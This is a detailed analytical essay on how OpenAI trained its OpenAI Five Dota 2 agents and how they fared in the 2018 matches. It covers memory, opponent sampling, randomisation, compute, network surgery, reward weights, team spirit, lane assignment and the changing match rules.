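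The value function can help only if the network can distinguish promising situations from poor ones. Most of the information it needs is in the current observation, such as the heroes' positions and health and which towers remain. The rest has to come from the LSTM's memory, which persists through the whole game even though training backpropagates gradients through only 16 timesteps, or about two seconds. Training can teach the network to store information that improves its outputs within that time. Once the network has learned to keep a fact from one timestep to the next, it can go on keeping it for minutes.

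But this method doesn't directly train the agents to remember a fact that is useless for two seconds and decisive five minutes later. It therefore probably made planning ahead easier to learn than adapting to an opponent. An attack on the middle tower is visible in the heroes' current positions, whereas recognising an opponent's plan may depend on a much earlier event that seemed unimportant at the time.

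### Choosing opponents

The agents played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older versions. OpenAI included the older versions to prevent what it calls strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to handle strategies its current opponent doesn't use.

For example, suppose early versions often push down a lane as five, and later versions counter this so well that the tactic disappears. An agent that plays only its latest self then gains nothing from knowing the defence, and further training may overwrite it. A human team could then win with a crude early push. Strategies can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each version beating the last but none getting better overall. If the agent also plays old versions that still push early, it loses games when it forgets the defence.

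OpenAI chose the older opponents by how useful they still were. Each past version i has a quality score $q_i$, and the system picks it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Every ten iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the past version beats the current agent, its score stays the same. If it loses, the score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

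where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. With 100 equally likely opponents, $Np_i$ is 1, so one defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1% less likely to be picked. Dividing by $p_i$ means that a rarely picked version loses more per defeat. On average, then, each score falls at a rate that depends on how often the version loses and not on how often it plays. When the agent improved quickly, the old versions soon dropped out, and when progress slowed, the games spread over a much wider range of them.

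The main run had reached iteration 81,821 by 17 August 2018. If OpenAI applied the ten-iteration rule throughout, the pool held about 8,000 past versions by then, all from the training of one network. Sahni (2018) argued that playing against past versions stabilises training without solving the problem. Past versions are mostly weaker than the current one, so the agent never meets an equal or stronger opponent with a different style, and training follows a single path that depends on its random starting point. The pool protects only against forgetting, while human players keep inventing new strategies.

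### Randomised games

OpenAI also added variety by changing the game itself during training, starting with the one-against-one bot. In March 2017 its first agent could beat scripted bots but played poorly against people. The team randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level, and the agent began beating people. When a test player later found a way to beat the bot consistently, increasing the randomisation made that player start losing.

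OpenAI Five kept these randomisations. In the version Berner and colleagues describe, heroes started each training game with small random changes to their level, experience, gold, armour, speed, healing rate and several other attributes. Without these changes, two copies of the same network would tend to play similar games from the same start. An unusually slow or rich hero leads to fights that evenly matched copies would rarely get into, and the network has to respond to the hero's actual attributes.

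OpenAI randomised Roshan's health during training to help the agents discover that killing Roshan was worthwhile. A new agent that attacks Roshan dies, so it learns to stay away and no longer tries by the time it is strong enough to win. OpenAI set Roshan's health in each training game anywhere from zero to the full amount, so that even weak agents sometimes killed Roshan and collected the reward. The June version played without Roshan, so this can only have affected later versions. The agents also deserve less credit for learning to fight Roshan, because OpenAI had made sure they would discover the benefit.

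The heroes on each team were also random. Random changes to the item lists exposed the agents to opponents with unfamiliar equipment, but a team with random items is usually weaker than one with carefully chosen items. The agents therefore learned about unusual items mostly from opponents weakened by them, whereas human players buy unusual items because they help.

This training gave the agents experience of many situations close to their own way of playing. It was less likely to expose them to a different kind of opponent, such as a team that deliberately avoids fights for 20 minutes.

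### The Rapid system

OpenAI ran the training on Rapid, its system for running reinforcement learning across many machines. The June setup used 128,000 CPU cores, mostly to play the game, and 256 graphics processors (GPUs) to train the network. The Register identified the GPUs as Nvidia P100s on Google's cloud.

In the mature version of the training loop, a worker machine runs a game and sends each observation to a separate group of GPUs, which run the policy on batches of about 60 observations and return the actions. After 256 timesteps, the worker sends the data from those timesteps to an optimiser, a GPU that does the training, and the game continues. Each optimiser stores incoming data in a buffer and draws random batches from it, typically 120 samples of 16 timesteps. It calculates how the parameters should change, and the system averages the results across all the optimisers before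 applying them. After 32 of these updates, which make up one iteration, the optimisers publish a new version of the parameters. The machines that run the policy switch to the new version, even in the middle of a game.

At first, the workers sent their data only at the end of each game. A game can take up to two hours on these machines, so the data could be thousands of updates old when it reached the optimisers. Berner and colleagues found that adjustments based on such old data were "often useless or destructive". Sending data in shorter segments during the game largely solved this problem. From 30 June to 17 August, the main run produced a new version of the model about every 50 seconds on average.

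The agents played 180 years of Dota 2 a day (900 counting each of the five heroes separately), or roughly two million 45-minute games. At normal speed, that would require about 66,000 games running at once. The mature system ran each game at about half speed, because the machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many games. If the June system did the same, it was running about 130,000 games at once, or one per CPU core.

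The amount of play mattered because the learning signal was weak. It is almost impossible to tell from one game whether a single teleport helped, because everything else that happens also affects the result. Averaging over 100 times as many independent samples makes the noise ten times smaller, so a small but consistent benefit becomes easier to detect. In the main run, each update used between one and three million timesteps, but timesteps from the same game are far from independent, so they reduced the noise less than the same number of independent samples would have. By April 2019, OpenAI had concluded that scale was the fundamental improvement it had needed.

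OpenAI measures training computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day. In its account of the Benchmark, it gives figures, revised in April 2019, of 8 for the one-against-one bot, 11 for the June model and 35 for the model that played on 5 August. Some of the increase from June to August must come from the larger network, which had about three times as many parameters. These figures probably leave out most of the cost. When Berner and colleagues calculated the computation for the whole run, they counted only the optimisers, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The GPUs that ran the policy and the CPUs that ran the games each accounted for about another 30%.

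Gwern cited Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that the June agents took 19 days to train, which at 180 years a day would be about 3,400 years of play. Gwern put the cost at about $1.1 million. By The International, OpenAI's total was about 10,000 years of play over a month and a half. A professional might play for a decade or two, so the agents learned from their games far less efficiently than people do. This inefficiency makes it hard for them to learn anything from a handful of games against a new opponent, though it isn't evidence against their having learned strategy.

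### Surgery

OpenAI normally trained each major revision from scratch. In the summer of 2018, the network was changing too often to do this, and Valve was also changing the game. The team therefore developed a method called surgery to keep the skill the agents had already learned.

OpenAI gives new parts of the network outgoing weights of zero, so the enlarged network plays exactly as before. Suppose a unit in one layer outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 2, giving 6. If a second unit with random incoming weights outputs 0.7 and its outgoing weight is 0, the next layer receives 3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0, which is still 6. Because the new unit's output isn't zero, changing its outgoing weight would change the result, so training can adjust that weight if the unit turns out to be useful. If the incoming weights were also zero, the unit would output zero and training would have no way to start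 using it. New observations are added in the same way, so they have no effect at first, but the network can learn to use them if they help.

The trick doesn't work for enlarging the LSTM, because the LSTM's units feed back into one another. Random weights would disturb the existing memory, and zero weights would keep all the new units identical. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM's size on 26 August, it gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably lowering the agent's rating.

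After each operation, OpenAI ran the system for several hours with a learning rate of zero so that the games and the optimiser's running averages could settle before the parameters changed. OpenAI also had to convert every past version in the opponent pool, because a faulty conversion would have left the agent practising against damaged opponents. Removing parts was harder than adding them, so the network kept some obsolete inputs, which were fed constants.

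Surgery probably also explains the two starting dates for the main run, 9 and 30 June, since the Benchmark network had inherited parameters across six major revisions. OpenAI later said that training up to The International took a month and a half, which fits 30 June better.

Without surgery, OpenAI could hardly have entered The International on the current version of the game. On 17 August, five days before the first match, it moved the network to Dota 2 version 7.19, which had new items and abilities. The team suspected that its agents weren't yet as good as the best humans, and in the last few days it tried risky changes in the hope of a sudden improvement, repeatedly adjusting the learning rate by hand. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure isn't the best way to choose such settings.

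## The reward, team spirit and lane assignment

PPO makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the agents' play depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to reward. OpenAI wanted them to beat professionals, but a game produces only one result, and when two untrained teams play each other, that result is mostly luck. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events during the game that players generally consider good, such as gaining gold and destroying towers. This practice is known as reward shaping. According to Berner and colleagues, the team wrote this reward at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

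### The weights

Berner and colleagues list the weights of the final system, from 2019. The main ones are:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | all five heroes |
| Taking the enemy Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | all five heroes |
| Gaining Roshan's Aegis | 5 | all five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | all five heroes |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | all five heroes |
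| Losing the courier | −2 | all five heroes |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | the hero |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | the hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | the hero |
| Last hit | −0.16 | the hero |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | the hero |
| Being outside the assigned lanes, per second | −0.15 | the hero |

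The Aegis is the item that Roshan drops. Barracks stand behind the third tower in each lane, and destroying them strengthens the attackers' creeps. Denying a creep means killing one of your own so that the enemy gets no gold for it.

Killing an enemy hero still earns a net reward despite the −0.6 penalty, because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward arrives gradually as the building loses health and one-third when it falls. Heroes attacking the middle tower therefore start earning reward with their first hits, which makes the attack easier to learn than if all the reward came when the tower fell.

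Health has a curved scale. A hero at a fraction x of its full health gets credit for

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

of the 2 points. Falling from full health to half costs about 0.56, and falling from half to zero costs about 1.44, plus another 1 for dying. The agents therefore had a reason to protect wounded heroes more carefully than healthy ones.

### The weights in June 2018

OpenAI's June announcement linked to a file with the reward weights in use at the time. Two outside accounts drew on it: Chauhan's slide deck *OpenAI Five Dota 2 RL Agent Teardown* (2018) and Kollortz's *Open AI 5*, a student report from Heidelberg University that lists many of the numbers.

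Most of the June values match the final table, including those for gold, experience and death. Kollortz gives only the bonus for destroying each building, which is exactly a third of the later total. The final system also gave a third of the total when a building fell, so OpenAI apparently never changed the value of a tower relative to gold. Denying a creep was worth slightly more in June, at 0.2. The list has no entry for the Aegis or the courier, presumably because the June game left out Roshan and gave each hero a courier that couldn't die. OpenAI kept the invulnerable couriers through the Benchmark.

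The only puzzling difference is the last hit, which is worth +0.16 in Kollortz's June file and −0.16 in the final table. The plus sign is probably right, since Chauhan also lists last hits among the positive rewards. Berner and colleagues explain the minus sign as a correction that lowers the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4. But a lane creep gives roughly 40 gold, worth 0.24, plus a little experience, so subtracting 0.16 would leave much less than 0.4, while adding it gives 0.4 or slightly more. Either OpenAI reversed the sign or the minus is an error in the paper. The difference matters little for judging strategy, because the reward for a last hit is small either way.

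The June agents also trained with a bug in their reward, which OpenAI found after they had already beaten amateur teams. The bug gave a large penalty for reaching level 25, the highest level a hero could reach. The forum user jsevillamol, in *jsevillamol's Shortform*, took this as modest evidence against the view that small errors in a goal grow into large failures once a system optimises for it. That seems fair, but heroes reach level 25 only in long games, so the bug left most of the reward intact. It may even have given the agents an extra reason to win early, which usually helps. A bug that rewarded dying would have tested the view better.

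### Subtracting the enemy's reward

Before training on these rewards, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own to stop the agents from finding situations that rewarded both sides, a real risk in self-play. Without the subtraction, if both teams farmed peacefully and every hero earned 2 points a minute, training would encourage them to carry on without fighting. With it, every hero in this example gets zero, and a team can earn reward only by doing better than its opponents.

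The subtraction also creates penalties that are not in the table. The table has no entry for losing a tower, but when a team destroys one, its average reward rises by 2.25, so each enemy hero loses 2.25. Similarly, a hero that dies loses 1 point, which lowers its team's average by 0.2, so each of the five enemies gains 0.2. After the subtraction, the rewards of all ten heroes always sum to zero.

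### Weighting by game time

A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start of a game can later kill a whole wave with one spell, so the end produces far more reward than the beginning. Berner and colleagues found that training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

where T is the time since the game began. An outer tower worth 2.25 at the start is worth 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.81 after 20. A barracks destroyed after 45 minutes is worth only 0.6, while a win is still worth 5. Late in a long game, then, the agents were training mostly to win.

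The factor has a side effect that Berner and colleagues don't discuss. It halves every 13.6 minutes, so for a reward of fixed size, such as a tower, it works like a second discount on top of γ. With γ at 0.9997, this cuts the half-life for towers from 5.1 minutes to about 3.7. For gold, the growth in what a hero can earn at least roughly offsets the effect. The half-lives that OpenAI published therefore apply fully to winning but slightly overstate how much weight the agents gave to a tower several minutes away.

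### Team spirit

A reward for one hero may be the result of something another hero did. A support who stuns an enemy, for example, may get nothing if a team-mate lands the killing blow. OpenAI handled this with a setting called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns a raw reward of $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose a hero lands a last hit that brings 40 gold and 20 experience. With the June bonus, that comes to 0.24 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.44. If its four team-mates earn nothing at that moment, the team's average is 0.088, and the rewards are:

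| τ | The hero that landed the last hit | Each team-mate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

The team's total is 0.44 in every row. Team spirit changes only how the heroes divide it.

Team spirit (τ) doesn't change the reward for a tower, because all five heroes already receive the same amount. But raising τ makes a tower worth more to a hero relative to its own farming. An outer tower is worth about five of the hero's own last hits at τ = 0 and about 26 at τ = 1.

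Suppose a hero is farming in the bottom lane while its four teammates attack the middle tower. Each of the five heroes receives 2.25 if the tower falls, whether or not it helped. The hero could land six last hits if it stays, while helping would raise the chance of destroying the tower from 50% to 90% and so add 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 to its expected reward. The six last hits are worth 2.64 to the hero at τ = 0, about 2 at τ = 0.3 and 0.53 at τ = 1, so it should keep farming in the first two cases and help in the third. Helping is better for the team as a whole, because it adds 0.9 to the expected reward of each of the five heroes, or 4.5 in total, compared with 2.64 from farming.

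The real goal is τ = 1, because heroes win or lose Dota 2 as a team. A hero that trains only on its own reward has an incentive to take last hits that a team-mate could use better, or to run from a fight in which its death would save two others. At τ = 0, such a death lowers the hero's reward by a full point. At τ = 1, it lowers the reward by only 0.2, and saving two team-mates from the same penalty prevents a loss of 0.4.

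But a high τ makes early learning harder. Berner and colleagues found that low values reduce the noise in training and give each hero a clearer signal about its own fighting. In a simplified calculation, where the five heroes' raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount, raising τ from 0 to 1 shrinks the effect of a hero's own action on its reward to a fifth. The noise shrinks only to about 45%, because the reward now includes the luck of four other heroes. Detecting the effect then takes five times as many samples as at τ = 0, whereas at τ = 0.3 it takes only 2 or 3% more. OpenAI could therefore give untrained heroes a small share in the team's success with little effect on how fast they learned, and raise τ once they could fight.

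The sources give slightly different ranges for τ. In June, OpenAI described raising it from 0 to 1, while Chauhan gives 0.2 to 0.97, and Berner and colleagues give 0.3 to 1 for the main run. Berner and colleagues report that τ reached 1 in that run before they added an item called Divine Rapier on 28 November 2018. They don't give its value in August, so the agents that played at The International that month may still have been training on partly individual rewards.

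Team spirit changes the rewards during training. It isn't used during a match, when the agents no longer learn, and it doesn't pass messages between the heroes. It makes it worthwhile for the hero in the bottom lane to help at the middle tower, but the hero can judge when to leave only because all five share nearly the same observations. Chauhan therefore slightly overstated the role of τ in crediting the team's coordination to this simple scheme.

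### Lane assignment

At some point, OpenAI noticed that the agents had settled into moving along one lane as a group of five and fighting anyone who came near. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. The group won fights and collected reward quickly, but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes, which would have been worth more in the long run. A single hero that went off to farm would probably have died or left its team-mates to lose a fight, so small changes in behaviour didn't lead to anything better.

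OpenAI assigned each hero to a random set of lanes at the start of every training game. A hero outside its lanes lost 0.15 reward points a second until a randomly chosen time, after which it could go anywhere. The agents received the assignments in their observations, so they could learn to play differently depending on where they were allowed to go.

An agent loses 3 points for spending twenty seconds outside its assigned lanes, more than the 2.25 it gains for destroying an outer tower and as much as it gains for a second-tier one. In a full minute it loses 9, more than it gains for winning the game. Time weighting doesn't change the comparison with towers, because it shrinks the penalty and the tower rewards equally.

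Team spirit changes how much of the penalty each hero bears. At τ = 1, the five heroes share it equally, so a hero that strays alone for 20 seconds loses only 0.6 points, which might be worth losing to help take a tower. If all five stray together, each loses the full 3 points at any value of τ. The penalty was therefore strongest against the habit OpenAI wanted to break, at least in games where few of the heroes were allowed in the lane the group chose.

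Lane assignment also discouraged some good play. A hero assigned only to the bottom lane was penalized for every second it spent helping at the middle tower. The random end time limited this problem, because the agents also practised moving freely from many different points in the game. Since the assignments were random, the agents couldn't learn from them which heroes belong in which lanes, or when five heroes should group up. OpenAI later found in a controlled experiment that lane assignment had made little difference.

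### How much strategy the reward supplied

One objection is that OpenAI put human strategic knowledge into the agents through the reward. The agents received points for taking towers and killing Roshan, whereas a new player has to find out that these matter. In gwern's Reddit thread about the June announcement, one commenter suspected that reward shaping was the main reason the system worked and that training would be intractable without it. gwern replied that OpenAI had also trained its one-against-one bot on wins and losses alone, with reasonable results. That is weak evidence about the full game, because with one hero on each side there is no team-mate to share credit with and much less of the map to control.

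The objection is correct for the events in the table. The fact that the agents take towers is not evidence that they discovered the value of towers, because the reward weights already assign one. The weights also set rough exchange rates, so for a hero training at τ = 0, an outer tower is worth as much as 375 gold. Lane assignment added the knowledge that heroes shouldn't spend the whole game in one group.

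Rewarding the right events also doesn't guarantee that the agents learn the best way to win. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe in this respect. Let Φ(s) be a score for how good situation s is. Adding the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which policy is best, because the agent pays back what it gained if the situation gets worse again. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply. The health reward comes close, since a hero that loses health and then heals ends up roughly even. The gold reward doesn't, because a hero keeps the points even if it later dies and loses the gold. An agent could therefore increase its shaped reward by farming in ways that don't help it win.

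OpenAI came across direct evidence of such a gap between the shaped reward and winning. It had once tried choosing team spirit (τ) at random for each training game and giving the agents the value as an input. It soon dropped the idea but left 128 unneeded parameters in the network. Someone debugging a failed surgery later set them to zero, and the changed agent won about 55% of its games against the original while earning about the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the reward. They couldn't explain why setting the parameters to zero helped. They also think that the reward probably influenced the agents' style of play, so some differences from human play may have come from OpenAI's choice of reward weights rather than a discovery about the game.

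But the weights leave most strategic decisions open, because each one is constant apart from the adjustment for time. An outer tower brings 2.25 points whether destroying it gives the team control of much of the map or leaves the attackers too far from a fight they are about to lose. The agents had to learn the difference from later events, through the value function. They also had to learn which of two towers to attack, whether to defend or counterattack, and which hero should get the gold. At τ = 1, all five heroes receive the same reward for a last hit no matter who lands it, so a preference for giving one hero the gold has to come from what that hero can do with it later.

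If each team destroys one of the other's outer towers, every hero gains 2.25 and loses 2.25, so the towers themselves add nothing to the shaped reward. An agent that learns to prefer some of these trades to others must base that preference on what follows them, such as safer farming or an easier attack on the next tower.

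## The matches of 2018 and their conditions

In June 2018, OpenAI Five beat every team it faced or at least won most of the early games. In August it played eight documented games against much stronger teams and won three. The rules changed between June and August, and again in the last week before The International, so the results don't form a single series.

The table lists the games from June to August for which OpenAI published a result. "Surrender" means the human team gave up before losing its Ancient.

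| Date | Opponent | Result | Length | Hero selection | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | OpenAI staff | win | 15:15 (surrender) | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| 6 June | OpenAI staff | win | 20:51 | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| 6 June | audience players | win | 31:33 | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| 6 June | audience players | win | 23:33 (surrender) | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
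| June | Valve staff | won every game | not given | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| June | amateur team | won two of first three | not given | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| June | semi-professional team | won two of first three | not given | mirror match | five, invulnerable |
| 5 August | audience volunteers | win | under 14 minutes | not given | five, invulnerable |
| 5 August | casters (the Benchmark) | win | 21:38 (surrender) | draft | five, invulnerable |
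| 5 August | casters (the Benchmark) | win | 24:56 (surrender) | draft | five, invulnerable |
| 5 August | casters (the Benchmark) | loss | 35:47 | audience chose the agents' heroes | five, invulnerable |
| 9 August | Team Secret | win | 17:00 (surrender) | draft | five, invulnerable |
| 9 August | Team Secret | loss | 48:46 | draft | five, invulnerable |
| 9 August | Team Secret | loss | 38:55 | draft | five, invulnerable |
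| 22 August | paiN Gaming | loss | 52:29 | set in advance | one, mortal |
| 23 August | Chinese stars ("Big God") | loss | 45:44 | set in advance | one, mortal |

The exact game lengths are from Berner and colleagues, and other sources differ slightly. OpenAI timed the first two Benchmark games at 21:37 and 24:53, and put the paiN game at around 51 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) describes both games at The International as lasting "close to an hour", which is too long for the second. The June lengths may be less reliable, because 20:51 and 31:33 appear again for later games in Berner and colleagues' list, which looks like a copying error.

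The table also leaves out some defeats. On 21 August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman tweeted that the agents had lost to several non-professional teams the week before. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) reproduces the tweet, but OpenAI never published the opponents, scores or rules.

### The June opponents

The agents improved quickly that spring. The version of 23 April was the first to beat OpenAI's scripted bot, and the version of 15 May won one game and lost one against the company's best staff team. Those players had a matchmaking rating of about 2,500, slightly below the median. In Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI recalled that the agents first beat his colleagues in May, in a 45-minute game.

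By 6 June, the agents were beating the staff team easily. They also beat a group of audience members rated 4,000 to 6,000 (90th to 99th percentile), who had never played as a team, and a team of Valve employees rated 2,500 to 4,000. Each of the last two opponents trained as a team: an amateur team rated 4,200 (93rd percentile) and a semi-professional one rated 5,500 (99th percentile). OpenAI expected to lose badly to both, but the agents won two of the first three games against each. OpenAI's wording implies that there were more games, but it didn't say who won them. The missing results matter because people can learn from one game to the next, while the agents' parameters stay fixed during a match.

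All these games were mirror matches in which both teams played Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. The agents had trained only with those five heroes, while the human players had learned a game with more than 100. The June results therefore come from a narrow version of Dota 2 in which the agents had specialized.

### Restrictions lifted by August

In July, OpenAI announced that it had removed the most significant restrictions. The main rules changed as follows:

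| Rule | June | 5 and 9 August | The International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero pool | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Wards, Roshan and invisibility | no | yes | yes |
| Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge, Infused Raindrop (items) | no | yes | yes |
| Divine Rapier and Bottle (items) | no | no | no |
| Summoned units and illusions | no | no | no |
| Scan (an ability that checks an area for enemies) | no | no | no |
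| Couriers per team | five, invulnerable | five, invulnerable | one, mortal |
| Game version | 7.13 | 7.16 | 7.19 |

Dot Esports confirms which items and abilities were still banned at the Benchmark. The Register wrote that players could use Bottle at The International, but this is probably a mistake, since Berner and colleagues say it was added on 12 October.

Some of the remaining restrictions may have helped the agents. One was the ban on illusions, which are false copies of a hero that players use partly to make opponents waste spells on the wrong target. Merlini, one of the Benchmark players, pointed out in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018) that without illusions the agents never had to guess which hero was real. The players first assumed that OpenAI had banned illusions to spare the agents this problem, but they later heard that OpenAI was worried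 that agents able to control several units perfectly would be too hard on human opponents. Berner and colleagues attribute the ban to the technical complexity that controlling several units at once would have added.

The larger hero pool tested how widely the agents' skill applied. Eighteen heroes make 8,568 possible teams of five, compared with one in June. This was still a small part of the game, since the 115 heroes Synced counted would make about 153 million teams.

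### How the agents drafted

The Benchmark was the first public match in which the agents chose their heroes. Their opponents were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, who ranked in the 99.95th percentile. Four of them had played professionally, and most worked as commentators at the time.

OpenAI built the drafting program in a week, using a winner-prediction output it had added to the network in late June. At the start, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each side, so the prediction on the first frame works as a rating of the line-ups. There are 8,568 ways to choose five heroes from 18, and 1,287 ways to choose the other team from the remaining 13, which makes 11,027,016 match-ups. OpenAI created an artificial first frame for each one and recorded the network's prediction.

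A tree search then chose each hero. In the method Berner and colleagues describe, the program picks the hero that gives the agents the best chance of winning if the opponents always make the reply that is worst for the agents. Suppose the agents have one pick left and the humans then have the last. If the agents take Sniper, their chance of winning is 60% if the humans reply with Lion, but only 45% if they reply with Axe. With Viper, the chances are 55% and 52%. The program takes Viper because its worst case is 52%, compared with 45% for Sniper. It can evaluate earlier picks in the same way by working backwards from the end of the draft.

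After the first draft, the network predicted a 95% chance of winning, although the line-ups seemed about even to human observers. After the second draft it predicted 76.2%, and the agents won both games.

For the third game, OpenAI let the audience (the Twitch chat, according to PC Gamer) choose the agents' heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up. The network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the agents lost.

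If these predictions were accurate, the chance of two wins followed by a loss was 70% (0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971), compared with 12.5% if each game had been a coin toss. This is mild evidence that the network could judge line-ups, though the third result was easy to guess. The network learned its predictions from self-play, so 95% was its estimate for a game against a copy of itself. The casters might have played better or worse than a copy with the same heroes.

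The draft makes it harder to judge from the Benchmark how well the agents played. If the 95% estimate was roughly right, they had a large advantage before the first game started. Fogged said afterwards that the human team would have about a 5% chance of winning if the agents drafted. The network had learned some strategy, namely which heroes work well together. But the draft also required planning each pick around the opponents' likely replies, and this was done by a search that engineers wrote.

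Opinions also differed on whether drafting was fair. In a Reddit thread on the second game at The International, one commenter called the draft the best part and wrote that if the agents had an 80% chance of winning, the humans would be exciting underdogs. gwern replied that people would complain if the humans lost in the draft, and quoted Brockman's remark that professionals didn't know which heroes and combinations were strongest within OpenAI's small pool.

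### Five couriers and constant attack

The courier rule was the other big influence on the early August games. In a normal game, a hero who is low on health after a fight has to leave, either to heal at the base or to wait for the team's only courier. The attack then stalls, or the remaining heroes continue outnumbered. The courier can carry items for all five heroes, but it can only be in one place at a time, and the enemy can kill it on the way.

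Under the old rule, each hero had its own courier, which nothing could stop, so all five heroes could stay near the enemy's towers when wounded and have healing items delivered. OpenAI acknowledged that this led the agents to develop their "signature high-pressure playstyle", with heroes constantly attacking towards the enemy base. The human teams presumably had the same couriers, but they had learned the game with one courier per team, while the agents had trained only with five.

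The scripts also contributed to this style. MoonMeander told PC Gamer that in the second Benchmark game, a courier brought a healing salve to an agent's hero mid-fight at exactly the right time, and the hero used it at once. "No way a human could have done that", MoonMeander said. The network controlled the hero's use of the salve, but a script had bought it and directed the courier that delivered it.

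Many observers felt the extra couriers made the Benchmark a different game from real Dota. OpenAI said it switched to a single courier because of this feedback, though it expected the agents to get worse for a while.

### The last week before The International

The agents began training with one mortal courier on 17 or 18 August. OpenAI's post of 23 August dates the change to six days earlier, while Berner and colleagues and gwern both give the 18th. The first match was on the 22nd. If training ran at a steady pace that week, Berner and colleagues' iteration counts suggest that only about 4% of the network's training up to that match used the new rule.

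In the same few days, OpenAI moved the network to version 7.19 of the game, removed the "cheating" observations and kept changing the learning rate by hand. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

The discount factor may have changed as well. gwern, citing Brockman, reported that the weight on future rewards now halved over 14 minutes. Brockman probably meant the 14-minute horizon used at the end of the main run, not a half-life. It isn't clear whether OpenAI made that change before the Benchmark.

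At The International, the agents no longer drafted. According to OpenAI, a third party provided the line-ups. *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* (gabhernandez, 2018) adds that the line-ups were meant to be even and that a coin toss decided which side of the map each team played. The Register was told that OpenAI and the tournament organisers had decided to select the heroes in advance to save time, and wrote that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on them. These accounts could all be partly true, and in each the agents lost the advantage of their drafting program. The coin toss mattered less, since an OpenAI researcher put the agents' advantage from playing on the better side at about 5% in a 2019 question session that gwern archived.

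The drafting program might not have worked well by then anyway. Brockman said that its win-probability output had got worse, probably because OpenAI had stopped training it so that it could concentrate on play, and that it had produced no reliable data for these games. OpenAI still wrote that the agents kept "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, which must have been mostly a human judgement.

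The opponents were also stronger than at the Benchmark. paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team, was one of the 18 in the tournament but had already been eliminated. Its players had won an average of $350,000 in their careers. The next day's team, which several outlets call Big God, averaged about $1 million. GosuGamers' *Five lessons learned from The International 8* lists BurNIng and Ferrari_430 among its players, and Win.gg's *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG* adds xiao8. Three of the team's five players had been teammates before.

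The plan was a best-of-three with a different human team each day, so OpenAI Five's second defeat ended the series. Unlike Team Secret, neither human team got a second game in which to use what it had learned, although Big God could watch the first match.

### Was the courier to blame?

After the second defeat, OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe the courier change had caused the loss. It thought the agents needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts.

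The private games on 9 August support this view. The agents played Team Secret with the old couriers, the old game version and a draft, and lost two of three games. Brockman ranked Secret fourth on the professional circuit and described the result as being "crushed", though the agents won the first game while Secret was adjusting to their style. So the agents could lose to a top team even without the changes that came a week later.

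But this doesn't show that the courier change had no effect. Secret was probably a better team than paiN, and agents that won a game against Secret might well have beaten paiN under the old rules. Synced reported that the switch to one courier made the agents play worse and that OpenAI lacked the time to fix this. Susan Zhang, one of the researchers, told the site, "We just don't have that much time right now." After the first defeat, Raiman speculated in Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) that the agents might not have fully adapted.

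Brockman's own explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement. In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, two days after the second defeat, he said the two key differences from earlier matches were the quality of the professionals and the removal of restrictions, including the one that had let the agents "regenerate health without having to abandon an attack". Perhaps OpenAI meant only that the agents would have lost with five couriers too.

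The unpublished defeats by non-professional teams may not settle the question. The agents had easily beaten former professionals on 5 August, so losing to weaker players soon afterwards would suggest that something had gone wrong. But Brockman's "last week" was 13 to 19 August, and the courier change came near the end of it, so the defeats may have happened before the change. They may also have come from experimental versions with a bad learning rate.

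The eight published games can't show whether the courier rule mattered either. The agents won three of the six games with five couriers and neither of the two with one, which were both at The International. If the courier rule made no difference and the five losses fell at random among the eight games, the agents would lose both games at The International 36% of the time. A proper test would have needed many games against similar opponents under each rule, with a network trained properly for both.

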